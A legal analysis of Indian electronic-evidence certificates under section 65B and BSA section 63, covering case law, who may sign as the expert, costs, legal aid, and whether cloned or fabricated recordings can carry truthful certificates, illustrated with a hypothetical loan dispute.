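Under the rule as Nariman stated it, the Jalna challengers' video should have been excluded from evidence, though they had done nothing wrong. He avoided this result by applying two Latin maxims, which hold that the law does not demand the impossible and that it excuses a person whom circumstances prevent from obeying a rule.

The Court had applied the same idea earlier, in a 1965 case from Kerala. A state electricity board wanted to buy out a private supplier when its licence period ended in December 1960. A new provision required 18 months' notice, but it took effect only in September 1959, about 15 months before that date. The board could not have given the notice in time, so the Court excused it.

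To be excused from producing a certificate, a party must first ask the person in charge of the device for it. If he refuses or ignores her, she must apply to the judge, who can order him to produce it. In a civil case, the judge can back a summons with an arrest warrant or an order attaching property. A criminal court can imprison someone for up to seven days for refusing to produce a document. If the certificate still has not arrived after the court has ordered it, the party has, in Nariman's words, "done all that he can possibly do", and no longer has to produce it.

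On that basis the Supreme Court dismissed Khotkar's appeals and ordered him to pay one lakh rupees in costs to each challenger. The impossibility exception therefore comes from a case that the challengers would have won on paper records, without the video. The returning officer's register recorded form 38 at 2.55 pm and every form from 39 to 64 at 3.00 pm, including Khotkar's, which were numbers 43 and 44. She admitted that those candidates had not been in front of her at 3.00 pm. Khotkar said he had handed his forms over at 2.20 pm, but the register had no entry for that time, and another candidate had been with the officer between 2.15 and 2.30.

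The lender cannot use the exception for a clip on her own phone, because she can sign the certificate herself. Suppose instead that she had put the call on speaker and only her brother's phone recorded it. He has emailed her the file, but the two have since quarrelled and he refuses to sign anything. She would have to ask him for a certificate, apply to the judge and wait for the summons. If he defied the court, she could go ahead without a certificate, though the judge would know less about where the file came from and might give it less weight.

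Family courts are a separate exception. Section 14 of the Family Courts Act 1984 lets them receive whatever may help them resolve a dispute. *Section 65B Not Mandatory for Family Courts* (Sourav, 2025) reports that the Madhya Pradesh High Court relied on that section in 2025 when it upheld a divorce for adultery that rested mainly on photographs. *S.65B Evidence Act Certificate Not Mandatory For Electronic Evidence Before Family Courts* (Gangajaliwale, 2026) describes a case in which the Karnataka High Court took the same view of video recordings. These decisions do not really conflict with *Arjun Panditrao*, because section 65B overrides the rest of the Evidence Act but not other statutes. The exception does not apply in ordinary civil courts, for example in a suit to recover a debt.

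### Filing late

*Anvar* required a party producing a record in evidence to produce the certificate with it. Nariman kept that rule for parties who could have obtained a certificate in time, but pointed out that section 65B sets no deadline. If a certificate is defective, or the person responsible has refused to give one, the trial judge must summon that person and require a proper certificate. The judge can do this at any stage until the hearing ends.

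Criminal trials need more care, because an accused person is entitled to see the prosecution's documents before the trial starts and the prosecution may not use the trial to fill gaps in its case. A judge may still let the prosecution file a certificate late, after considering whether this would cause "serious or irreversible prejudice" to the accused. Whether the accused may file one late depends on the justice of the case. Subject to these limits, Nariman also approved a Delhi High Court decision that contemplated supplying a missing certificate on appeal. Whether an appeal court can accept a first certificate is therefore open to argument.

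A strict judge could read the words "at each instance" in section 63(4) of the BSA as the deadline that section 65B lacked. But the new Act keeps the judge's general power to order the production of documents, and it would be strange if Parliament, three years after *Arjun Panditrao*, had silently removed the option of filing a missing certificate late.

According to the Delhi High Court, a trial court dismissed a recent money suit solely because the plaintiff had not filed a section 65B certificate. The plaintiff asked for a review and then won a decree on the same claim for 23.9 lakh rupees plus interest at 12 per cent a year. The defendants appealed.

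The power to cure defects applies to the certificate and does not entitle a party to introduce new recordings at any time. Das (2026), in *Pen-Drive Evidence Cannot Be Introduced At Belated Stage During Trial Without Proof*, reports a forgery trial in which a party tried to file a pen drive that allegedly held a dead patient's voice. The Madhya Pradesh High Court refused because the conversation was about medical negligence, which was unrelated to the forgery, and late evidence must be clearly relevant and capable of proper proof.

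### Keeping the data behind the certificate

If a certificate arrives years late, the opponent may have nothing to check it against. The licences of phone and internet companies required them to keep call and usage records for a year, after which they could destroy them. If the police collect a printout during that year but obtain the certificate afterwards, the company's data may be gone when the accused disputes the printout, which Nariman called a "perilous position".

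The Court therefore directed these companies to store securely, and apart from their other data, any record that investigators seize, so that the defence can summon it later or use it to cross-examine a witness. The direction applies until the government makes its own rules under section 67C of the Information Technology Act, which carries up to three years in prison for an intermediary that deliberately fails to keep data as required. Nariman also asked the authorities to consider draft rules on receiving, retrieving, authenticating and preserving electronic records, which a committee of five High Court judges had written in 2018. The Court wanted these rules to have legal force.

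The duty to preserve data starts with a seizure during an investigation, so it does little for private litigants. In the loan case, if the borrower says there was no call on 3 March 2025, the best evidence is the phone company's record, which would show whether the two numbers were connected that evening and for how long. If the company deletes its records after a year, it will delete this one in March 2026, possibly before the judge has reached the question of proof. The borrower's lawyer should ask the court to summon the record as soon as he sees the clip.

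### Arguments for and against the strict rule

The best-known argument against the rule, made in *Shafhi Mohammad*, is that it shuts out genuine evidence held by people who cannot certify it. Nariman answered that this premise was "wholly incorrect", because a party can always ask a judge to order the certificate. His answer is a good one when the person with the device is within reach and likely to obey a court, but it fits the Jalna case less well, since the challengers there spent more than a year asking and the officials ignored the High Court.

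The High Court's reasoning in the same case may offer a stronger argument. A witness in court takes an oath and faces cross-examination, while a certificate only states matters to the best of the signatory's knowledge and belief, so it is hard to see why a court should accept the certificate but not the witness. Nariman's reply, that section 65B(4) would otherwise be pointless, is not very convincing. Under section 69 of Britain's Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could show that a computer was reliable with either a certificate or a witness, and a court could insist on the witness. The certificate was still useful because it saved time when nobody seriously disputed the computer's reliability.

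A better defence of the rule is that a certificate identifies the device and a responsible person in writing before the argument begins. An opponent who has never seen the phone can then investigate them, whereas testimony may not reveal these details until the witness is in the box. That is a reason to require a certificate from those who can supply one, and *Arjun Panditrao* reaches roughly that position through the summons and the impossibility exception.

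Ramasubramanian's concurring opinion called for a "relook" at section 65B and compared it with the rules in other countries. Britain had already dropped its version of the rule. US federal courts have accepted certificates for electronic records since 2017, but a party may call a witness instead. Canadian law presumes that a record system is sound if the opposing party kept the record, or if an outsider kept it in the ordinary course of business. Under the Canadian rule, the Jalna challengers would probably have needed no help from the officials. Nariman also described the British change, but he returned to the Indian text and did not treat the change as a reason to relax it. Parliament reconsidered the law in 2023 and kept the certificate requirement.

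### Bringing the device to court

An original electronic record does not need a certificate. *Anvar* recognised this exception, noting that the High Court could have played the original campaign CDs if the police or the Election Commission had seized them. In *Vikram Singh v. State of Punjab* (2017), a man had recorded a ransom call on a cassette and given it to the police. Three judges held that the cassette needed no certificate.

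Nariman explained that the exception applies when the owner of a laptop, tablet or phone goes into the witness box and proves that she owns or operates the device on which the information was first stored. If the information is on a network that nobody can bring to court, a certificate is the only way to prove the information. The exception therefore helps individuals with phones but is little use to banks and phone companies, whose records are on servers.

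The lender could therefore produce her phone instead of the pen drive, testify that the phone is hers and play the clip. She would not need the certificate, but she might have to part with her phone while the case lasts, and the borrower's lawyer could cross-examine her about the evening of the call. This route would not keep out a clip that someone fabricated on the phone itself.

For CCTV the equivalent is the digital video recorder, or DVR. Verma (2026), in *CCTV Footage Admissible Without Section 65B Certificate If Original DVR Is Produced*, reports a murder appeal in which the Andhra Pradesh High Court accepted the original DVR as primary evidence and rejected the challenge to its footage. A disc made from the recorder is still a copy, even when the recorder is also an exhibit, so the footage can be open to challenge if the trial judge watches the disc instead. In the Kerala High Court's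 *Umer Ali v. State of Kerala* (2025), the defence argued that the trial court had relied on a DVD that was supposed to be a mirror image of the DVR's footage and had no certificate.

The distinction between original and copy suits paper better than digital files. Ramasubramanian quotes the barrister Stephen Mason, who compares digital images to raindrops that merge and then separate. If someone edits a digital photograph and then undoes the edit, no viewer could tell the result from the first image, and it is hard to know which is the original.

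### What section 57 of the BSA changed

The BSA's wider definition of primary evidence is meant to deal with this problem. Section 57 keeps the old definition and adds four explanations about electronic records. Vidhi Judicial's *Section 57 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023* reprints Explanations 4 and 5, and Indian Kanoon has the text of 6 and 7.

| Explanation | What counts as primary evidence | In the loan case |
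|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each file, where a record is stored "simultaneously or sequentially in multiple files" | A second copy that the phone saves by itself, and perhaps the pen drive too |
| 5 | A record from proper custody, "unless it is disputed" | The clip, until the borrower disputes it |
| 6 | Each stored recording, where a video is stored and at the same time transmitted, broadcast or transferred | Nothing, since the clip is audio |
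| 7 | Each automated storage, including temporary files, where a record sits in several storage spaces | A temporary file of the call that the phone has not yet deleted |

The lender's copy on the pen drive is a second file, stored after the first one. It is unclear whether this makes it primary evidence under Explanation 4, which would mean it needs no certificate.

Read broadly, the BSA's explanations of primary evidence could let in copies of electronic records without the safeguards of section 63. *Admissibility of Electronic Records* (2024), an analysis of the Bill that became the BSA, warned that these explanations erase the line between originals and copies. In its example, someone moves CCTV footage from a DVR to a USB drive, and both versions would be primary evidence. The BSA's definition of a document gives the broad reading some support because it includes electronic records directly.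 The 1872 Act's definition did not, as Nariman explained in 2020, and section 65B treated electronic records as documents only when its conditions were met. A paper on the Allahabad High Court's website concludes that electronic records are now admitted like other documents, under the usual rules on primary and secondary evidence. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *The Evolving Enigma* likewise reads sections 57 and 61 as classing electronic records as primary evidence.

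The narrow reading confines the explanations to files that a system creates as it runs, such as backups and temporary files. On this reading, a person who copies a clip to a pen drive is making a copy in the old sense and needs the certificate. Several parts of the Act support this view. Explanation 3, which Parliament carried over from the 1872 Act, provides that copies of a common original are not primary evidence of what the original contained. Section 61 gives electronic records the same legal effect as other documents, but "subject to section 63". Section 63 also has an overriding clause, as the judges noted in passing in the Supreme Court of India's *Pune Bar Association v. Union of India* (2026). If every copied file were primary evidence, almost nobody would need the certificate, even though Parliament designed a form for it that requires two signatures and a hash value. Nariman made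 a similar argument about section 65B(4), but it is more persuasive here because the broad reading really would leave section 63 with very few uses.

Courts seem to be leaning towards the narrow reading. In a 2026 case under the new Act, the Himachal Pradesh High Court required compliance with the conditions in section 63 and treated *Anvar* as having settled the law on certificates. Other High Courts do not have to follow it, and the Supreme Court has yet to reconcile sections 57 and 63. Until it does, a party who relies on the broad reading and files a pen drive without a certificate risks losing the evidence, which would be much worse for her than having to complete the form.

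Explanation 5 could be read as a compromise in which only disputed records need a certificate. This would spare parties a formality when nobody doubts the record. But the Act does not define what counts as a dispute. If a bare denial is enough, the borrower can force the lender to produce a certificate by adding one sentence to his written statement. If he has to give a reason, the judge must hold a mini-trial about the clip before deciding whether to admit it.

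It is also unclear whether a disputed record is still primary evidence on the phone that first stored it. The better view is that it is, because the phone still holds "the document itself", which is primary evidence under the opening words of section 57. Explanation 5, read literally, could mean otherwise. If the better view is right, a dispute would only stop the lender from relying on Explanation 5. She would then have to testify and prove her phone in the way that *Arjun Panditrao* describes, or file the certificate for a copy.

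### Recordings that convicted when witnesses would not speak

The Kerala High Court's decision in the Madhu lynching appeal shows how much can depend on whether a court admits recordings. In February 2018 a mob in Attappady, Kerala, killed Madhu, a young tribal man with a mental illness, after accusing him of stealing rice. Forest officials, shop workers and local residents later watched the CCTV footage in court and said they could not identify anyone, sometimes while they themselves were on the screen. The remaining evidence came from three CCTV cameras, six mobile phones, the GPS chip in one of those phones and call records on servers in Pune. Jennath (2026) reports in *Madhu Lynching Case* that on 25 May 2026 the High Court upheld the convictions of 12 men and acquitted the first accused. Metro Vaartha's *Kerala HC sentences 12 to life in Madhu lynching case* reports that the 12 received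 life sentences.

In *A Judgment On Electronic Evidence*, Pisharadi (2026), a former judge of the High Court, describes how the court used video footage and call records. The defence argued that the footage proved nothing unless witnesses described what it showed. The court disagreed. Following a 2025 Supreme Court decision, it held that once a party satisfies section 65B, a video is evidence like any other document, and the judge can watch it and draw conclusions without a witness to narrate it. It took the same approach to call records, holding that the phone company's officer must prove the records are genuine but does not have to read out each call.

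Identifying the accused in the footage required further evidence. A photographer had taken pictures of each accused after arrest and proved them in court with a section 65B certificate. A forensic expert compared those pictures with the faces in the footage. A resident who had known the accused for years named them on screen and then in the courtroom, and the trial judge also compared the footage with the men in the dock. The certificate got the photographs admitted, and the rest of the evidence connected the accused to the killing.

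The High Court called electronic evidence "inherently reliable in its essential nature". That goes too far as a general statement, and the court did not need it on these facts. The recordings were convincing because they came from many separate devices held by different people, and they matched one another and the account of a man who knew the accused. The loan recording, by contrast, comes from a single phone belonging to the person who wants the money.

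Pisharadi adds that most district court judges find even the basics of this subject very difficult. A five-lakh loan dispute would normally start before a district court judge.

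## Who may sign as the expert and who can afford one

The lender needs someone to sign Part B before she can submit her pen drive to a district judge. Section 63(4) requires "an expert" but does not define the word. If it covers anyone with real computer skills, she can look for a technician in her own town. If it covers only Examiners of Electronic Evidence, whom the central government designates under section 79A of the Information Technology Act, no private specialist could sign, however skilled, and she may have to send her phone to another state.

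### The Madras ruling

Justice G.R. Swaminathan chose the narrow reading in the Madras High Court's *R. vs. B* (2024), though the case did not depend on it. A husband who had sued for divorce in 2019, alleging cruelty, adultery and desertion, filed his wife's call history as evidence. He had downloaded it from the phone company Jio while he had her phone, and he signed the certificate himself. Swaminathan rejected the document because only a responsible person at Jio could certify Jio's records, and because the husband had invaded his wife's privacy to get it. The privacy ground is now doubtful, since the Supreme Court refused in the Vibhor Garg case to exclude a recording merely because the speaker had not agreed to it.

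The 1872 Act governed the divorce, so the judge did not need to interpret the BSA. Srinath Sridevan, a senior advocate whom he had asked to assist the court, urged him to do so anyway because litigants would soon need the new certificates. Swaminathan started from section 39(2) of the BSA, which makes an examiner's opinion relevant when a court has to form a view about electronic information. Under an explanation to that section, the examiner "shall be an expert". He concluded that an expert notified under section 79A must complete Part B.

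That does not follow, because a rule that every examiner is an expert does not exclude other experts. A better argument for his reading, which he did not make, is that section 39(2) is a special rule for electronic records, and in *Anvar* the Supreme Court held that a special rule on electronic records overrides the general ones.

The government admitted to Swaminathan that it had notified only a handful of examiners, and none in Tamil Nadu. Sridevan asked him to read the provision loosely, so that anyone with special skill in computer science could sign. He declined because he thought this would amount to rewriting section 79A, but said he might reconsider if the government did nothing. He ordered the central government to notify enough experts for Tamil Nadu within three months, and advised having some in each district.

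### Where the notified examiners are

The Delhi High Court's *Circular No. 186/Rules/DHC* (2026) reproduces the official list of laboratories as of 27 May. It had 21 laboratories, including one in Tamil Nadu, in Chennai. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) added five more laboratories to the list on 9 July.

| Place | Notified by 27 May 2026 | Added on 9 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
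| Delhi | 7, of which 4 are military | 1, for drones only |
| Gujarat | 3 | 0 |
| Himachal Pradesh | 2 | 0 |
| Kerala | 2 | 0 |
| Telangana | 2 | 0 |
| Goa | 1 | 1 |
| West Bengal | 1 | 1 |
| Chhattisgarh | 1 | 0 |
| Karnataka | 1 | 0 |
| Tamil Nadu | 1 | 0 |
| Maharashtra | 0 | 1 |
| Rajasthan | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 5 |

MeitY's *Notification S.O. 3806(E)* (2026) gave Maharashtra its first examiner, a state laboratory in Mumbai. The four other additions were a central laboratory in Kolkata (*Notification S.O. 3805(E)*, 2026), a forensic university's Goa campus (*Notification S.O. 3807(E)*), the Rajasthan state laboratory in Jaipur (*Notification S.O. 3808(E)*) and the Border Security Force's drone laboratory (*Notification S.O. 3809(E)*). *Notification S.O. 3810(E)* only replaced the navy's existing entry. After these additions, Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, where more than 300 million people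 live, still had no examiner.

The ministry describes two of the seven Delhi laboratories as "for civil purpose". The other five presumably do not accept phones from private lenders. State forensic laboratories mostly serve the police and the criminal courts, so a listed state laboratory may not be available for a debt claim either.

The number of examiners has grown slowly because the entry conditions are demanding. India TV reported that the government set up its scheme nine years after a 2008 amendment provided for examiners, starting with a pilot of three to five laboratories. India Code records that the central laboratory in Hyderabad was notified in March 2018. Only government bodies can apply, and individuals cannot become examiners. STQC, the directorate that assesses applicants, says in its *Notification of Forensic Science Laboratory as Examiner of Electronics Evidence* that a laboratory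 goes through two on-site assessments and then review by an apex committee. The assessors look at its staff, licensed tools, premises, quality management and experience.

The ministry also approves each laboratory for particular disciplines. STQC lists digital audio separately from mobile devices, and the ministry approved none of the five July laboratories for audio. Four of them can examine phones, so they could copy the clip from the lender's handset and hash it, which is enough for Part B. Their approval does not cover giving an opinion on whether the voice is the borrower's.

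### What the Supreme Court decided in May 2026

The Pune Bar Association is in Maharashtra, which had no notified examiner when the Supreme Court took up the association's petition. The association asked the Court to strike down section 63(4) and the form as manifestly arbitrary, a ground on which Indian courts can invalidate an irrational or capricious statute. Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justices Joymalya Bagchi and Vipul Pancholi disposed of the petition on 22 May without asking the government to respond.

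In *Pune Bar Association versus Union of India and Others* (2026), the Supreme Court of India found that requiring a hash value and an expert's certificate had a rational connection with the purpose of the law and was not arbitrary. The judges said that electronic records are open to "continuous mutation and modification", and that changes in technology, including AI and deepfakes, had made it necessary to review the old Act. They compared a hash value to a fingerprint, calling it "a sure way of identifying and verifying digital data", and said that the expert's certificate supplies "an additional layer of authenticity".

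A law passes this test if its requirements are sensibly connected to its purpose, even if they cost more than they are worth. The judges did not discuss what an expert charges. They mentioned deepfakes, but the passages they quoted from the government's statement of reasons do not.

Counsel then turned to the Madras ruling and argued that litigants could not comply because there were so few notified bodies. The judges responded by reading the two parts of section 39 together. Section 39(1) is the general rule that makes the opinion of a specially skilled person relevant on science, art or "any other field". Section 39(2), the only part Swaminathan had relied on, deals with examiners. The judges noted that, unlike the certificate provisions, it has no opening words that override other rules, so it need not displace section 39(1). On that reading, they found it "possible to hold" that a person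 outside section 79A may sign Part B if "unimpeachable material" satisfies the court that he has special skill in computer science and cyber forensics.

The judges stopped short of holding this. They were not going to hear the government, so they gave no conclusive opinion and left the question of law open.

| Point | Status in the order |
|---|---|
| Section 63(4) and its form are not arbitrary | Decided |
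| The Madras finding on Part B does not bind other courts | Decided |
| A skilled person outside section 79A may sign Part B | Observed |
| AI and deepfakes make electronic records harder to admit and weigh | Observed |
| Whether Part B is reserved for notified examiners | Left open |

Lawyers are already blurring these categories. The law firm JSA, in *Supreme Court of India clarifies scope of expert certification* (2026), writes that the Court "held" that other skilled persons may sign, although it also notes that the question remains open. SCC Online's *Hash value is an electronic fingerprint* separates the ruling on validity from the remarks about experts. *Unseen Burden Of Electronic Evidence* (Makhija and Sharma, 2026) says the Court repeated that oral evidence cannot replace the certificate, but that rule comes from *Arjun Panditrao*, and the order does not mention it.

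The wider reading looks right. It fits the word "an" in section 63(4) and leaves section 39(2) with a purpose, because a notified laboratory is automatically an expert while anyone else has to prove their expertise. Earlier case law also gives it some support. The Delhi High Court (2025) has quoted *K. Ramajayam*, a Madras judgment from 2016, when the government had not yet notified anybody. The Madras judges therefore called the special provision on examiners "mute" and considered the work of two state forensic scientists under the general rule on experts.

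A trial judge in Tamil Nadu may now accept a private expert but does not have to. The lender's safest course is to file the certificate with proof of her expert's training and past forensic work. If the judge still refuses the expert, the certificate is defective. Under *Arjun Panditrao*, she can ask to replace it at any time before the hearing ends, but she would have to pay for the second certificate too.

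### What a signature costs

Makhija and Sharma argue that the cost of examining a device, extracting the data, writing a report and certifying the result can be substantial. A company or the police can afford it more easily than an individual with a phone. Neither they nor the Supreme Court's order give prices, so any estimate of the burden would be a guess.

The expert's fee would be hardest on people with small claims. If the fee were 15,000 rupees, an invented figure, it would cost the lender 3 per cent of her five-lakh claim, and she would probably pay. A tenant suing for a deposit of 30,000 rupees would spend half of what he hopes to recover, so he might leave the recording out or not sue.

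Matrimonial cases produce large numbers of chats, photographs and voice notes. The certificate form has room for several hash values, so one certificate should cover forty voice notes from the same phone, although a second phone probably needs its own. Family Courts can waive the certificate, but other courts also hear matrimonial cases. The Madras divorce, for example, started in a subordinate court in Paramakudi.

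Expert certificates also take time to obtain. The student article published by the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy describes government laboratories as already overburdened, with vacancies and inadequate equipment, and predicts that routine certificates would slow criminal cases too. Siasat's *TGFSL gets 'Government Examiner of Electronic Evidence' status* reports that the notified state laboratory in Telangana analyses about 50 cases a month involving damaged devices and hard disks. Hashing a file from a working phone is much quicker than recovering data from a broken one, but if every civil litigant in the state had to use the same laboratory, their requests would delay criminal cases.

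The central government is funding forensic capacity. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Cyber Forensic Laboratories* (2026) reports projects worth 244.89 crore rupees (about 2.4 billion) for 30 states and territories. That averages roughly eight crore each, which must cover DNA analysis as well as cyber forensics.

Yet much of the cost argument depends on the expert doing work that Part B does not require. An expert can sign honestly after watching the lender copy the clip, running a free program to compute the file's hash and writing down its 64 characters, which might take half an hour. If courts accept private experts and read the form literally, competition should keep the price low, at least in cities. A litigant faces a large bill if she has to pay for a full forensic examination, or if only a few distant laboratories may sign.

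### Experts for people on legal aid

Zeeshan Ekhlaque and Aman Bhide have asked the Delhi High Court for a uniform, state-funded system through which people on legal aid can get an expert whenever section 63 calls for one. Their public interest petition, reported by Thapliyal (2026) in *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On PIL Seeking Free Forensic Assistance*, is against the National Legal Services Authority (NALSA), which oversees free legal aid, and the Union ministries of law and home affairs. It does not ask the court to strike down the certificate. On 19 August 2026 Chief Justice D.K. Upadhyaya and Justice Tejas Karia issued notice, which means only that the respondents must reply.

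No later order seems to have followed. *Constitutional But Unfunded* (Seth and Kumari, October 2026) also starts from the August notice.

The lender could benefit even if she is fairly well off, because Indian law entitles women to legal aid whatever their income. The borrower would normally have to be poor, in custody or in another listed group to qualify. He also needs an expert, because Section 63 requires the lender to bring one but gives him nobody to check that expert's work. The petitioners recognise this need when they refer to evidence that a litigant wants to rely on or to challenge.

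The cost of such a scheme depends on who may sign as the expert, which the Supreme Court left open. If any demonstrably skilled person may sign, a legal services authority could keep one trained technician in each district, who could handle several phones a day. If only notified examiners may sign, people receiving free help would still have to wait in a laboratory's queue. According to Thapliyal, the petitioners themselves say that Part B requires an expert to examine both the record and the device. On that view, the technician would need to do much more than hash a file, although the form does not ask him to report any findings.

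### Whether a cheap signature is worth having

Defenders of a strict definition of "expert" can reply that a signature anyone can buy would add nothing. The Vidhi article similarly warns that, without standards for private experts, parties will comply superficially, and those with money may collect several certificates while a poor defendant cannot contest even one. It adds that in criminal trials an expert need appear only if the other side formally disputes the report. Disputing a report is free, but a lawyer who has never worked with hash values may not know there is anything to dispute.

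A notified laboratory would be a better signatory in some respects, because assessors have checked its methods and it has no stake in whether the lender gets her five lakh. But it would sign the same Part B and certify the same facts.

The expert's signature attests to the record's origin and hash value, both of which the lender has already affirmed in Part A. It adds little assurance about the hash value, because the borrower's lawyer could detect an error in a few seconds by hashing the file on the pen drive himself.

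The expert's statement about origin is more useful. If he copied the clip from the lender's phone himself, someone other than the lender can testify that the phone held the file on the day he signed. Without him, she could have taken the clip from any computer and named the phone on the form. A careful expert might also notice that the phone's log has no call from the borrower on the evening in question, and refuse to sign. However, Part B has no field for the call log, how the file got onto the phone, or whether the expert saw the phone. It also has no field for his qualifications beyond his designation, so a judge looking for "unimpeachable material" would have to find it elsewhere.

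The Supreme Court had to decide only whether the law was rational, and a limited check is enough to meet that standard. Part B provides such a check on where the file came from, but not on whose voice is in it.

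## Whether a truthful certificate can accompany a fabricated recording

Suppose the lender finds an expert who copies the clip from her phone himself and hashes it in front of her. They both sign a certificate in which every statement is true. The clip could still be a clone, for the following reasons:

1. The signers make statements about a device, a copy taken from it and the copy's hash value.
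2. Anyone can put a fabricated audio file on a phone that works properly and belongs to the person who signs.
3. The phone copies a fabricated file, and a program hashes it, exactly as if it were genuine.
4. Every statement in the certificate can therefore be true of a fabricated recording.
5. If a forger can get the same certificate as an honest party, the certificate does not help a judge tell their recordings apart.

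Indian legal writers have made versions of this argument. Pandit and Shetty (2026), in *Digital Deception*, call the certificate "a process certificate, not a content certificate", and mention a forged recording of someone acknowledging a debt. TaxGuru's *Deepfakes & Electronic Evidence* adds that the Supreme Court decided *Anvar* and *Arjun Panditrao* when the main worry was an altered copy of a genuine recording. No one in either case alleged that a recording had been synthetic from the start.

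### Five false records

The argument is easiest to test on particular cases. In each of these, somebody offers a false record with a section 63 certificate.

| False record | False statement on the form | Condition in section 63(2) open to challenge | Where the truth might come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice note that someone forwards to the lender | None | Ordinary course, on a strict reading | The person who sent it |
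| A clone played aloud and recorded by her phone | None | Ordinary course, if she rarely records | Proof that the borrower was elsewhere |
| A chat under a false contact name | None | None | The number behind the name |
| Footage altered before the police seize and hash it | None that the signer knows of | The record must reproduce or derive from what went in | Another copy of the footage |
| Any record whose signer lies | The lie, for example about the device | Whichever one the lie concerns | The device that the signer named |

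The person who certifies a forwarded voice note can be honest even if the recording is fake. If the lender's brother clones the borrower's voice, sends the lender the recording and tells her that the borrower sent it to him, she can truthfully certify that she owns the phone, that it works and that voice notes arrive on it every day. She can even write "voice note received from my brother" on the form. Section 63(3) treats several devices as one if people regularly use them for the same activity, but that hardly covers the laptop her brother used to clone the voice, which she has never heard of.

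Replaying a cloned voice is harder to catch. If the lender plays it through a loudspeaker and records it with her phone, the phone makes a real recording of sound played in her kitchen at the time the file gives. She could bring the phone itself to court instead of a copy without weakening her case. If she claims that the borrower spoke to her in person, she does not need a call log to support her.

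A lender can fabricate a chat without AI. She saves her cousin's second number under the borrower's name, and the cousin sends a message promising to repay the five lakh rupees by Diwali. The lender's screenshot is a faithful copy of her screen, which shows the name she chose. If somebody asked for the number, the phone company's subscriber record would soon show whose it was.

*When Seeing is no Longer Believing* (Reddy, 2026) describes someone who downloads a genuine CCTV recording of a crime, replaces the offender's face with an innocent person's and saves the result on a device. Reddy considers a certificate for that device "technically accurate". This is debatable, because section 63(2) requires the record to reproduce or be derived from information that went into the device in the ordinary course, and no camera recorded the innocent person's face in the scene. The altered video is literally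 derived from camera footage, but the better reading is that "derived" covers only routine processing such as compression, so the condition fails. However, a police officer who seizes and hashes the file two days after the alteration does not know about it, and the printed paragraph in Part A omits this condition.

Only the lying signer is certain to put something false on the form. If the lender made the clone on a laptop but names as its source a phone that never held it, that entry is false and she has committed an offence. She has little reason to take that risk, because she can copy the clone to her phone first and make the entry true. To win, she has to lie about whose voice is in the clip, but the form does not require her to identify the speaker, so she tells that lie in her pleadings and in the witness box.

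### Whether a fake can arrive in the ordinary course

The best objection to the argument is that section 63(2) sets conditions on the information as well as the device. Under the wording of the old section 65B, which Nariman quotes in full and section 63 largely keeps, information "of the kind" in the record must regularly enter the device in the ordinary course of its owner's activities. The record must then reproduce or derive from "such information". On this view, forging admissions is not part of anyone's ordinary activities, so a lender who imports a clone has not met the conditions, and the judge must exclude the clip even if the certificate looks perfect.

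The ordinary-course requirement works well for the machines the drafters had in mind, such as a bank's system that records transactions as they happen. If a clerk adds a false entry to help a lawsuit, that entry was not made in the ordinary course, even if it looks like the entries around it.

Phones are different because almost anything can arrive on them in ordinary use. People receive forwarded audio from relatives, save clips from group chats and download files they never open. Since the condition concerns the kind of information, a cloned voice note seems to meet it as easily as a genuine one.

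A judge could instead ask whether this particular file arrived in the ordinary course. This stricter test would exclude a clone that the lender had copied to her phone by cable, but the judge would first have to find out where the file came from, which the certificate does not establish. The test might also exclude a genuine recording if someone recorded a single call because she expected a dispute. It would still not exclude the replayed clone if the lender often used her phone's recorder.

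The knowledge-and-belief standard weakens the objection further. The lender who trusts her brother can honestly affirm that his voice note reached her phone in the ordinary way, which is all the section requires of her. If she is mistaken, the condition is still unmet, but nothing in the certificate would lead the judge to question it.

The objection is still useful to a borrower who has evidence, because the certificate is only evidence that the lender has met the four conditions for admission. If he can prove that the clip came to the lender's phone from a laptop with a voice-cloning program on it, he can ask the judge to exclude the clip instead of giving it little weight.

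Another phrase in the Act might help more. Section 63(4) refers to a certificate "describing the manner" in which the electronic record was produced. At present the lender can leave that description blank. If courts applied the phrase to the making of the recording as well as the copy, and followed Nariman in treating the description as compulsory, she would have to write something like "my phone recorded a call from the borrower at 7.10 pm on 3 March 2025". A forger could write the same, but she would then have signed a specific false statement that the phone company's records might contradict.

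### Admission is not proof

Many lawyers would accept the argument but say it matters little. The certificate only makes the clip admissible, and the lender still has to prove that the borrower spoke the words. TaxGuru's *Electronic Evidence Under Section 63* points out that neither *Anvar* nor *Arjun Panditrao* obliges a judge to believe a certified record.

The strength of this reply depends on how well the remaining safeguards work against a clone, starting with the six tests for recordings in *Ram Singh*.

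| *Ram Singh* test | Forwarded voice note | Clone replayed in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| The maker, or someone who knows the voice, identifies the speaker | The lender does so, honestly and wrongly | The lender does so, and lies |
| The maker proves the recording accurate | Fails, because no maker testifies | The lender testifies that it is accurate |
| The party rules out tampering | Nobody has altered the file since the brother made it | Nobody has altered the file since the phone saved it |
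| The statement is relevant | Passes | Passes |
| Someone sealed the recording and kept it safely | Passes from the date of sealing | Passes from the date of sealing |
| The voice is audible | Passes | Passes |

The *Ram Singh* tests are a better safeguard than the certificate against the forwarded voice note. The lender did not make the recording and cannot vouch for its accuracy, so a judge applying the tests would want to hear from her brother, whom the borrower's lawyer could then question about the file. The replayed clone would still pass the tests unless the judge disbelieved the lender.

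The remaining rule is that a court needs very strict proof of identity when the alleged speaker denies the voice. A witness who sincerely recognises the voice cannot provide that proof alone if a clone would sound the same to him. In 1985 a judge could reasonably give a familiar listener's evidence great weight, since only a talented mimic could have fooled the listener. *Ram Singh* does not specify what counts as strict proof, so a judge today can require more evidence without departing from it.

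Cross-examination is the next safeguard, because the borrower's lawyer can question the two people named in the certificate. TaxGuru suggests asking the expert how he extracted the file, when he computed the hash value, and whether he knew the device's condition himself or relied on what someone told him. The lender can expect questions about why she recorded the call, where the rest of it is, and why she waited five months to certify it.

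TaxGuru also gives the hypothetical example of a company whose CCTV footage shows a warehouse fire starting after hours, when only one contractor's team was on site. The footage's certificate is in order, but no witness can explain who had access to the recorder between the fire and the laboratory. TaxGuru calls the footage "close to worthless", which goes too far. A gap in custody means someone could have altered the footage, but a judge would still want some reason to think someone did.

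Cross-examination is better at exposing lies than honest mistakes. The lender who believes her brother would answer every question about the voice note truthfully, and probably convincingly.

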